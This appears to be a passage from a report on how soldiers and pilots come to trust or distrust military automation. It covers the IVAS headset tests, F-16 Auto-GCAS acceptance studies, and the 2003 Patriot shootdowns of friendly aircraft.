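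The praise doesn't prove that the system worked well, either. Charlton was comparing it with paper maps in a sandstorm, and even a flawed tracker could easily be better than those. When the Pentagon approved full production in 2004, DOT&E wanted further tests to address 12 performance and reliability deficiencies. In March 2005 the ground-radio version did worse than the satellite version had in earlier tests, according to DOT&E's *Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below (FBCB2)/Blue Force Tracking (BFT)*. An upgraded version proved effective for combat in a 2011 test.

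### The IVAS test of 2022

IVAS was much more ambitious than Blue Force Tracking. In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion over ten years to turn its HoloLens headset into military equipment. The wearer looks through a transparent display that can show a map, a compass and pictures from thermal and low-light cameras. A wireless link adds the view from the rifle's sight. The soldier also carries a small computer, a radio and three batteries.

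Charlton could ignore the screen on his door, but a soldier who distrusts the IVAS map still has to look through the headset, because it sits in front of the eyes and replaces night-vision goggles.

The Army held its main test at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired on three ranges (individually, in pairs and in squads), by day and by night, with both sets of equipment. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* gives these results:

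- The company accomplished its missions more successfully with its existing equipment.
- On the range for pairs, soldiers with IVAS hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly.
- Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, eyestrain, headache, nausea or neck strain.
- Soldiers preferred their existing equipment. They complained of poor vision in low light, poor display quality, bulk, unreliability, restricted side vision, and difficulty in shooting and in telling friend from foe.

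Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022) reports that more than 80 percent of the soldiers who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours.

These soldiers' existing equipment included Nett Warrior, Land Warrior's successor, which already gave them a digital map. They preferred it to the headset, so they weren't rejecting digital maps in general.

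DOT&E's public summary gives no hit rates or acceptance percentages, and the test involved one company of soldiers with only one mission for comparison. The soldiers probably had much more practice with their old goggles, which could explain part of the gap in shooting. But their complaints matched their results, and DOT&E had seen problems with the low-light sensors, the display, the field of vision and the link to the rifle sight in earlier trials. Microsoft had worked on the display before a trial in March 2022, but the improvement varied from one headset to another, and soldiers were no happier with the sensors or with their own ability to spot the enemy.

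### The argument over soldiers' acceptance

The month before the test began, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) criticised the Army for never deciding how much acceptance from soldiers would justify buying the headset, although it had surveyed them during development and made changes in response. The Army planned to buy 121,500 headsets, and the auditors warned that it could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use.

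The survey results were both positive and negative, but the percentages are blacked out in the public version. The auditors wanted the Army to set a minimum level of acceptance before its next major trial. DOT&E's dates put that trial in March, a month before the audit came out.

The Army replied, fairly, that $21.88 billion was the ceiling of a ten-year contract, including possible sales to other services and foreign armies. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, puts the eventual cost at about $1.8 billion, or about a twelfth of that ceiling.

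The Army also argued that soldiers' acceptance shouldn't be the key factor in a decision on production. The assistant secretary responsible for buying equipment pointed out that soldiers had at first been slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. He argued that tiredness, weather and familiarity with the old equipment all affect what soldiers think of a new device. The auditors agreed that there was a tension, but thought that with a target, officials would at least know whether soldiers wanted the headset and could function in it. Programme officials had told the auditors that soldiers wouldn't use IVAS unless they loved it.

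The assistant secretary's examples are all devices that survived. Suppose soldiers dislike 20 new devices, the Army drops 15, and soldiers come to depend on the other five. People who remember only those five may conclude that early dislike fades, even though three-quarters of the disliked devices failed. But he was right that early opinion can mislead. A strict minimum score in July 2006 might have kept Land Warrior out of Iraq. A minimum score makes more sense alongside a direct comparison with existing equipment, which can show whether soldiers' complaints reflect how the device performs.

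### The redesign and the end of the programme

The Army bought about 5,000 headsets of version 1.0 and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor. It left the other faults to be fixed in version 1.2, which had a new shape. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), the redesign also narrowed the field of view from 70 degrees to 60.

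Microsoft built the first 20 sets of version 1.2 largely by hand, and soldiers assessed them in 2023. Army managers then wanted changes to the hinge and more work on the software. Microsoft delivered ten revised sets that December, and soldiers tried them early in 2024 (Breaking Defense, 2024). In spring 2025 Major General Christopher Schneider said the Army had received "really great feedback from soldiers" on version 1.2 (Breaking Defense, *Army continues iterating on IVAS*, 2025). The Army still had no plans for a mass purchase.

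In February 2025 Microsoft asked to hand the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. The Army agreed in April and, DOT&E reports, cancelled the operational assessment planned for that month of version 1.2, the version meant to address the soldiers' objections.

In 2025, soldiers patrolling the US–Mexico border wore IVAS version 1.2 to look for migrants and plotted reported sightings on a shared map. In *Soldiers using IVAS headsets, Dronebusters at the US-Mexico border* (Nieberg, 2025), Captain Zander Wiesehuegel, a company commander, said his soldiers needed about three nights to become comfortable with the devices. This is the closest thing to evidence that users came to like IVAS over time, but it is weak, because Wiesehuegel was speaking for his soldiers and their job was to watch and report rather than to shoot. Their version also had better weight distribution and adjustable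 settings to reduce symptoms, so we can infer little from their experience about whether anyone could have got used to version 1.0.

The Army and GAO disagree about how good version 1.2 was. In Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, an Army spokesperson says that its low-light performance and reliability had improved sufficiently, with "minor improvements" to its form, but that the Army couldn't afford to produce it at scale. GAO concluded in July 2026 that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed either the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. Neither gives test results that would settle the disagreement about low light. They may disagree less about weight, since the Army claimed only minor improvements to the headset's form.

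GAO also found that the programme had collected soldiers' feedback from the beginning but had not used it enough in the design. The Army never operationally tested version 1.1.

### The successor

The Army calls the replacement programme Soldier Borne Mission Command and has given prototype contracts to Anduril ($159 million) and a start-up called Rivet ($195 million). It is using version 1.2 headsets as stand-ins while it works out what the new equipment should do.

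Anduril's first prototype of a successor to IVAS is a pair of glasses with a bar of night sensors that folds down over them. Army Rangers tried it in the summer of 2026. Quay Barnett, an Anduril executive, said in DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) that the display weighs about 110 grams and that some functions that used to take 21 button clicks now take two. Like IVAS, though, the prototype had a problem with night vision. Barnett said the sensor bar wasn't the right solution for use at night and that Anduril would replace it with a digital display closer to the eye.

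The Rangers' opinions were not public in August because Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote them. Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototype glasses by October, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). The Army may choose a design for production in fiscal 2028.

The public evidence on soldiers' opinions in 2025 and 2026 therefore comes second-hand, from a general, a captain and government auditors. Only the general and the captain were positive.

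### Which objections go away

The objections to the two systems differed in what it would take to remove them:

| Objection | System | Possible cure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper maps are good enough | Blue Force Tracking | Practice on real tasks | Charlton gave up paper maps |
| Senior officers will interfere | Blue Force Tracking | Restraint by senior officers | Justice said that they didn't interfere |
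| Too few vehicles have it | Blue Force Tracking | More sets | Platoons still lacked sets during the invasion |
| Too heavy on the head | IVAS | Lighter parts or better balance | GAO found the problem unsolved in version 1.2 |
| Poor vision in low light | IVAS | Better sensors | The Army and GAO disagree about version 1.2 |
| Nausea, headaches and eyestrain | IVAS | A new display, and perhaps practice for some wearers | No published comparison for version 1.2 |
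| Slower shooting and fewer hits | IVAS | A new display, better sensors and practice | No published comparison for version 1.2 |

Experience can resolve an objection when the device already works and the operator hasn't yet found that out, as was the case with Charlton's. Fairly ordinary changes, such as issuing more sets or moving weight around, can resolve others. Issuing the device only to leaders, as with Land Warrior, spares most soldiers the weight, but this is harder with a headset meant to replace night-vision goggles, because every soldier needs to see in the dark. In another headset, EagleEye, Anduril moves the battery from the head to the chest plate.

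Persistent objections concern what the device does to the wearer or the wearer's performance, and they last until engineers change the device. Practice can't improve a sensor that works poorly in the dark. Nausea is a less certain example, because some people get used to motion sickness, and a 72-hour mission may be too short to show this. But soldiers who feel sick within three hours may have to fight before they have time to adapt. If a device makes soldiers shoot worse, more experience with it could well make them trust it less.

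Soldiers who say "I don't trust it" could have either kind of objection, and they don't always know which. Independent measurements help tell the two apart. Testers had found FBCB2's friendly positions generally accurate years before Charlton's crew preferred paper, although they tested the radio version and his crew used the satellite one. With IVAS, the measurements showed that soldiers' distrust in 2022 was fairly well calibrated, so the Army would have gained nothing by talking them out of it.

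These two cases show that soldiers' early dislike of a system can fade and can also be justified, but not which is more common. Both systems are well known because one was a wartime success and the other an expensive failure. A fair estimate would need to cover every device that soldiers disliked in testing, including those the Army quietly dropped. The comparison is also uneven because Charlton's crew took Blue Force Tracking to war, while the Army never fielded IVAS 1.0, so nobody knows what soldiers would have thought of it after a year.

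## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. American squadrons have flown with it since 2014. Researchers questioned pilots about it before it arrived and for three years afterwards, so pilots' opinions of it are much better documented than opinions of any of the soldier displays.

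Auto-GCAS acts without waiting for a pilot's decision, but pilots can override a recovery or turn the system off, which is why Lyons and colleagues consider trust critical. Pilots rely on it mostly by leaving it switched on, which takes much less effort than carrying a 16-pound computer.

Pilots' trust in the system was moderate at best in the first year and very high by the third. Stories of rescues probably raised it more than pilots' own rescues did. There is little evidence on whether pilots now take more risks.

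### How the system works

The Air Force wanted to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious after a hard turn. These crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe five steps:

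1. The system finds the aircraft's position on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It works out a profile of the nearby ground from the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control once the danger has passed.

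In training, pilots learn the same manoeuvre that the system performs. The test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed gave this familiarity as one of their reasons for trusting the system.

### Thirty years of development

Work began in 1984 on an experimental F-16. The first version used a radar altimeter to measure height and covered only part of the aircraft's range of flight conditions. Engineers added the terrain map in the early 1990s. According to Niedober and colleagues, the Air Force treated the system for years as support for other tests, and by 1996 it had run out of money for the work. Sweden then joined as a partner, which kept development going.

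In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A 2005–06 study for the Pentagon found that the rate of ground collisions hadn't changed despite many new warning systems, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. The Air Force began installing it in F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate ground collisions in the last two months of that year, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

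Many pilots hadn't wanted Auto-GCAS, and slides that the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, reproduced in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community". Some of the resistance came from higher up. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports the idea that ground collisions weed out the weak. Some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system. Combat equipment also tended to get money before safety equipment, so supporters promoted Auto-GCAS as improving both combat capability and safety.

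### Design rules and the nuisance budget

The designers worked to three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not hurt the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede. It must not interfere with the mission, so it must be free of nuisance activations.
3. Avoid collision.

Preventing crashes is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the design priorities. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. The designers estimated that Auto-GCAS could have prevented up to 98 percent of past ground collisions. Suppose a more cautious version could prevent all of them when switched on, but stepped in too early so often that pilots switched it off on one flight in 20. If crashes were equally likely on every flight, that version would prevent only 95 percent.

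To apply the second rule, engineers had to learn when a recovery feels premature to pilots. In flight tests, pilots flew at terrain under various conditions and pulled up by hand when they were no longer comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, which helped engineers tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

The engineers used these flights to derive the "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a recovery stops feeling premature and the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up would just clear the ground. The limit was 1.5 seconds. Pilots also wanted an aggressive recovery that used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, because they would fly it that way themselves at such a late point.

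Earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground. Height works badly because the room a pilot needs depends on the speed and angle of the dive. For an aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle *γ* that pulls up at *n* g, the height at which 1.5 seconds remain is roughly

1.5 *v* sin *γ* + (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)]

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the height lost in 1.5 seconds and the second is the height lost in the pull-up. The formula assumes flat ground, level wings, constant speed and an instant pull. For a 5-g pull at 230 metres per second (about 450 knots), it gives:

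| Dive angle | Lost in 1.5 seconds | Lost in the pull-up | Height at which recovery should start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 60 m | 20 m | 80 m |
| 30° | 172 m | 178 m | 350 m |
| 60° | 299 m | 635 m | 934 m |

A system that always intervened at 350 metres would suit the middle case, but it would be a nuisance in the shallow dive and act too late to save the aircraft in the steep one. A limit in seconds suits all three. Niedober and colleagues add that the time limit is the same for every type of aircraft, because the pull-up calculation already accounts for differences in how aircraft fly.

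The 1.5 seconds also limited how cautious the engineers could be. The terrain map, the sensors and the prediction of the recovery are all slightly inaccurate, so the software has to start the recovery a little early to be safe, and the whole allowance had to fit within the 1.5 seconds.

The same figure explains why a warning would not be enough. Earlier research had found that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least two seconds to react and begin a proper recovery. A warning two seconds ahead comes half a second too early for pilots' comfort, and a later one leaves them too little time to react. The designers removed this delay by automating the recovery, which also works when the pilot is unconscious.

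### The chevrons

Auto-GCAS shows the pilot when it is about to act. Two chevrons (arrowheads) appear on the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen through which the pilot looks forward. They move towards each other as the danger grows. When 1.5 seconds remain, they meet and the aircraft pulls up.

The test pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Those in favour said the chevrons let the pilot recover before the system did. Others feared that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Koltai and colleagues found that pilots in developmental testing typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those in operational testing wanted them on.

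### What the test pilots thought

The 15 test pilots in these interviews were aged 28 to 65 and had a median of two and a half years' experience with Auto-GCAS. Besides the lack of nuisance alerts, they trusted the system because of its reliability, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre. They also knew the engineers and managers and thought highly of them, which some said had raised their trust before they flew with the system.

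Eleven of the pilots marked their first and latest levels of trust on a graph, with the system's capability on one axis and trust on the other. A diagonal line showed calibrated trust. Most pilots started well below the line and ended slightly below it, which Koltai and colleagues take as a sign of healthy scepticism. But the pilots judged both trust and capability themselves, so the graph shows only that they believed their trust was calibrated.

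The researchers also asked the pilots how much automation they would accept, on a ten-point scale from a human who does almost everything to a computer that does everything and decides whether to tell anyone. Niedober and colleagues report that 65 percent chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the human. Fighter pilots evidently don't object in principle to a machine taking the controls. However, these pilots had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made their answers too positive.

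Several test pilots thought that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves. This attitude pointed to trouble in the squadrons, because a pilot who held it could think the system reliable and still turn it off.

### Three years in the squadrons

The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners then studied operational pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results for the F-16:

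| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and were often confused by it, and many early errors added to the uncertainty. Pilots trusted Auto-GCAS more when they saw more benefit in it and thought it performed well. Their trust also varied with how strongly they expected automation in general to be perfect.

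*Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* analyses a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, evidently the same one. Thinking the system useful was strongly related to using it, while ease of use was only moderately related to usefulness. That makes sense for a tool that runs in the background and gives pilots little to find difficult. The survey can't show whether thinking the system useful led pilots to use it, since pilots who already leave it on may be more likely to call it useful.

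In first-year interviews reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), operational pilots showed the same healthy scepticism as the test pilots and generally trusted the system appropriately. When something went wrong, they tended to blame hardware rather than the system's design.

Blaming hardware protects pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS, because a faulty part in one aircraft is little evidence of problems in the rest of the fleet. It may not lead to good decisions, though, because a pilot has no protection on a flight where a fault disables the system, whatever he or she thinks of the software. Lyons notes that technical information was important here, and it would let pilots know when hardware was in fact to blame.

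To the researchers' surprise, pilots also said that activations didn't harm reputation. This probably means a pilot's standing among colleagues, and if so, pilots have one less reason to switch the system off. Some people in the profession think that good pilots don't crash, so a recovery by computer could easily have embarrassed a pilot.

Several other things changed over the three years in which trust rose. Pilots gained experience, the researchers passed complaints to engineers who improved the system, and instructors added Auto-GCAS to the F-16 curriculum. Some of the pilots surveyed in the third year may have learned to fly the F-16 with Auto-GCAS already installed. Lyons gives no average scores and doesn't report how many pilots took part more than once, and the number surveyed fell by almost half. The table therefore shows that opinion in the squadrons improved, but not how many individual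 pilots changed their minds.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues also compared experienced and novice F-16 pilots in 2017. They expected the novices to trust the system more and to be more at risk of complacency. Trust was about equal, but the novices reported more potential for complacency. Complacency scores are a poor guide to who will misuse a tool, so this result is a reason to watch how new pilots fly but doesn't prove that they fly carelessly.

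### Stories of rescues

By the third year, nearly all the pilots trusted the system, although about two-thirds had never experienced an activation. Most of them must have learned to trust it in some other way.

Lyons reports that pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS came partly from practice with the F-16's Pilot Activated Recovery System, which a disoriented pilot can use to order a recovery. From the second year, pilots had to use this system in training, so they could feel the manoeuvre without first getting into danger.

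The stories seem to have mattered more. Good and bad stories circulated in the first year, and an early rescue strongly increased trust. Lyons described the rescue of a student pilot as the "tipping point", because there was a video of it.

The student was training with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron when he lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. His head-up display recording shows Auto-GCAS rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up as he regains consciousness and pulls up too. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) drew attention to the video that September, when the event counted as the system's fourth confirmed "save". By the third year of the study, it was "kind of legendary" among F-16 pilots.

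The video is good evidence that Auto-GCAS can rescue an unconscious pilot. It is also evidence against the belief that only weak pilots need help, since anybody can black out. But it can't show how often the system fails or activates needlessly. Pilots hear about rescues because they are dramatic, and hear less about flights that were uneventful or merely annoying.

False stories spread in the same way. Before Auto-GCAS reached the squadrons, Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that it didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used other systems with similar names. The researchers suspected that opponents had started some of the rumours. This rescue may have had more effect than the three before it because a recording is harder to dispute than gossip.

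Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count for the F-16, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The page is undated and parts of it were written in 2019, so the current total may well be higher. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also credits the technology with saving three F-22s.

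Even 12 rescues among more than 600 equipped F-16s is only about one for every 50 aircraft. A squadron could go for years without a rescue, so its pilots' opinions of the system would depend heavily on news from elsewhere.

Air forces are convinced the system is worth having. It was added to the F-35 in 2019. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation after losing an F-16 in January 2026. The US Navy is about to start installing it on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026). Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December. Governments and commanders made these decisions, and they don't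 have to give up the controls themselves, so the decisions are weak evidence about pilots' trust.

### Switching off and nuisance activations

In the first year of the field study, policies differed between units. Some flew with Auto-GCAS off, and some turned it off for formation flights. Lyons doesn't report how common this was or whether it stopped. This is unfortunate, because whether pilots leave the system on is the most direct measure of reliance that the Air Force could have. Pilots can praise the system in a survey and still turn it off before take-off, which leaves them without its protection.

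Nuisance activations didn't disappear either. In the second year, pilots became increasingly concerned about a new kind, which Lyons doesn't describe. Engineers had a fix on the way by the third year, but trust had already risen to its highest level.

This fits poorly with the simplest version of the designers' theory, in which trust depends only on nuisance activations. Lyons's explanation is that pilots understood the problem, could predict it and could do something about it. By then they were also sure of the system's benefits. A pilot who has watched the video may accept a needless pull-up that would have seemed intolerable in 2014. But the tests in the 1990s had probably kept nuisance activations fairly rare from the start, and the field study does not show that pilots would have tolerated frequent ones.

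### Do pilots fly lower?

Auto-GCAS could also make pilots too confident. Its designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots come to believe that it will always save them, they may fly lower or more aggressively and treat a safety system as a combat tool. Promoting it as an improvement in combat probably added to this risk.

The fear has some basis. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower and felt more comfortable doing it. Ho and colleagues also found, in the first year of service, that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations.

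By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which they dive at a target on the ground and fire the gun. This changed how they flew, and some test pilots had predicted it. The chevrons could make strafing safer if they remind a pilot who is concentrating on the target to pull out, or more dangerous if pilots delay the pull-out until the chevrons have almost met. Lyons gives no pull-out heights or accident figures that would show which has happened.

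By a rough calculation, if the system prevents a fraction *e* of the crashes that would otherwise happen, pilots would have to get into 1/(1 − *e*) times as many deadly situations to cancel its benefit. If it prevents 98 percent, they would have to get into 50 times as many, so even a marked increase in risk-taking would leave them safer than before.

But the 98 percent is an estimate from past crashes in which the pilots weren't relying on a computer to save them. If pilots deliberately flew near the system's limits, small errors in the map or sensors would matter more and the figure could fall. If it fell to 80 percent, five times as many deadly situations would erase the gain.

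Koltai and colleagues proposed an experiment in which some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without them, to see whether either group changed its altitude from a baseline. The Air Force could check for such a change on real missions by comparing flight records from before and after 2014 for similar units on similar tasks. Interviews are less suitable because a pilot may not notice a gradual change in altitude and has little reason to admit to flying recklessly.

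## The Patriot missile system and the shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003

The soldiers who operated the US Army's Patriot air-defence system learned to trust it in training, whereas F-16 pilots came to trust their collision-avoidance system over three years, helped by a rescue they could watch on video. In spring 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the software reported an enemy missile and the operators believed it. They trusted it too much, but other failures also contributed, and the F/A-18 might have survived if one officer had understood the effect of his order.

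### What Patriot leaves to its crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. The computer classifies each track (an object the radar is following) as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. It bases the classification on the object's flight path and other characteristics, including its response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF). In IFF, the battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen.

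Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes for the system.

- In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it.
- In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The operator can also abort a missile in flight in either mode. Patriot is a decision-support tool in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it also acts by itself, as the F-16's system does.

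The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the mode.

Patriot crews could not always stop an automatic launch in time. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), an article on Military.com, quotes a log from about 12 hours before the Tornado was hit. A battery had automatically engaged a target that didn't exist, and the missile launched before the crew could override the system.

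### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

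The missing reply must have looked like confirmation. But the computer had already used it to classify the track, so it was not a second piece of evidence. Better evidence could have come from four places:

- **The Tornado's transponder.** The inquiry concluded that it had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. A reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the engagement.
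- **A second, unencrypted IFF code.** All coalition aircraft used it, but the battery didn't have the codes loaded.
- **Other units.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and it couldn't see the wider air picture.
- **Waiting.** If the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

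Once the symbol appeared, the crew's only alternative to firing was to wait, which would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, without explaining the figure. The inquiry's figure is probably better, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, though Hawley may be counting from a later point. A minute would give a crew time to watch a track before firing, while ten seconds would allow little more than accepting or rejecting the symbol.

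The criteria were also too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Batteries put their launchers on standby, which let them leave the computer in automatic mode but kept it from firing.

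The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings on the shooting down of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over Iraq on 2 April. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the command centre for the batteries marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that the track was a missile.

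That confidence was reasonable only if the reports were independent. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile once in 1,000 observations. If the errors are unrelated, both radars will show one together once in a million. If the same interference causes both errors, both radars will show one once in 1,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence that the missile is real.

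According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

The officer had either forgotten the mode or never known it. He trusted the track too much, but he didn't decide to shoot. More general scepticism about the software might not have helped him unless he also understood better how it worked. According to official findings quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, soldiers also violated the procedures for readying a launcher.

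An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. NBC News reports that White saw the launch and that the missiles destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later, which supports Hawley's view. Central Command, which ran the war, announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Where the trust came from

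Patriot became famous in the 1991 Gulf War for shooting down Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 percent, but congressional auditors later credited it with no more than four of 47 Scuds. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) call the public argument that followed unprecedented in scale. Within the Army, however, Hawley saw self-congratulation lead to complacency and then to reliance on automatic mode.

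The Army already had reasons for doubt. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots had fired at phantom targets in 1991, and that an Army official admitted in September 1992 that stray signals from American equipment were responsible. Hawley had also heard of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence and argued for caution with automatic mode, without success. The Army later cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews.

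Hawley quotes a description of the Patriot culture by 2003 as one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The RAF's inquiry described the training similarly. It found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

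Operators learned little about the errors they were supposed to catch. A series of tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. *Machine Failing* cites a finding that testers had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither fixed the problem nor covered it in training. Hawley adds that developers assumed operators would compensate for such faults but never tested whether they could.

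A crew with this preparation had no way to judge how much to trust the system. Charlton, the commander who gave up his paper maps in Iraq, could check his screen against the ground around him, but a Patriot crew rarely sees a real missile, and successful drills may teach it only that the symbols are right. Pilots had more reason to notice the errors, because Patriot radars often locked on to their aircraft. In his last e-mail home, quoted by UPI (2003), White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns. Two days after the Tornado was lost, an F-16 pilot who believed that a Patriot radar had targeted him fired at the radar and damaged it.

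### Right about missiles, wrong about aircraft

The crews were right to think that Patriot could stop missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war.

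The arithmetic shows why. If software labels a fraction *f* of friendly flights as missiles and recognises every real missile, then with *A* flights and *M* missiles the share of missile warnings that are false is *fA* / (*fA* + *M*). Suppose that *f* is one in 10,000:

| | Friendly flights | Enemy missiles | False warnings | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
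| Iraq in 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 4.1 | 31% |

The software is equally accurate in both rows, but a crew that believes every warning will do very well in the first and badly in the second. The real figures for 2003 follow a similar pattern. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but by Hawley's count two of the American batteries' 11 engagements, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. His count evidently leaves out the shot at the non-existent target. Only one of the 11 targets was identified as an anti-radiation missile, and it was actually the Tornado.

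### Identification, communications and the limits of blaming trust

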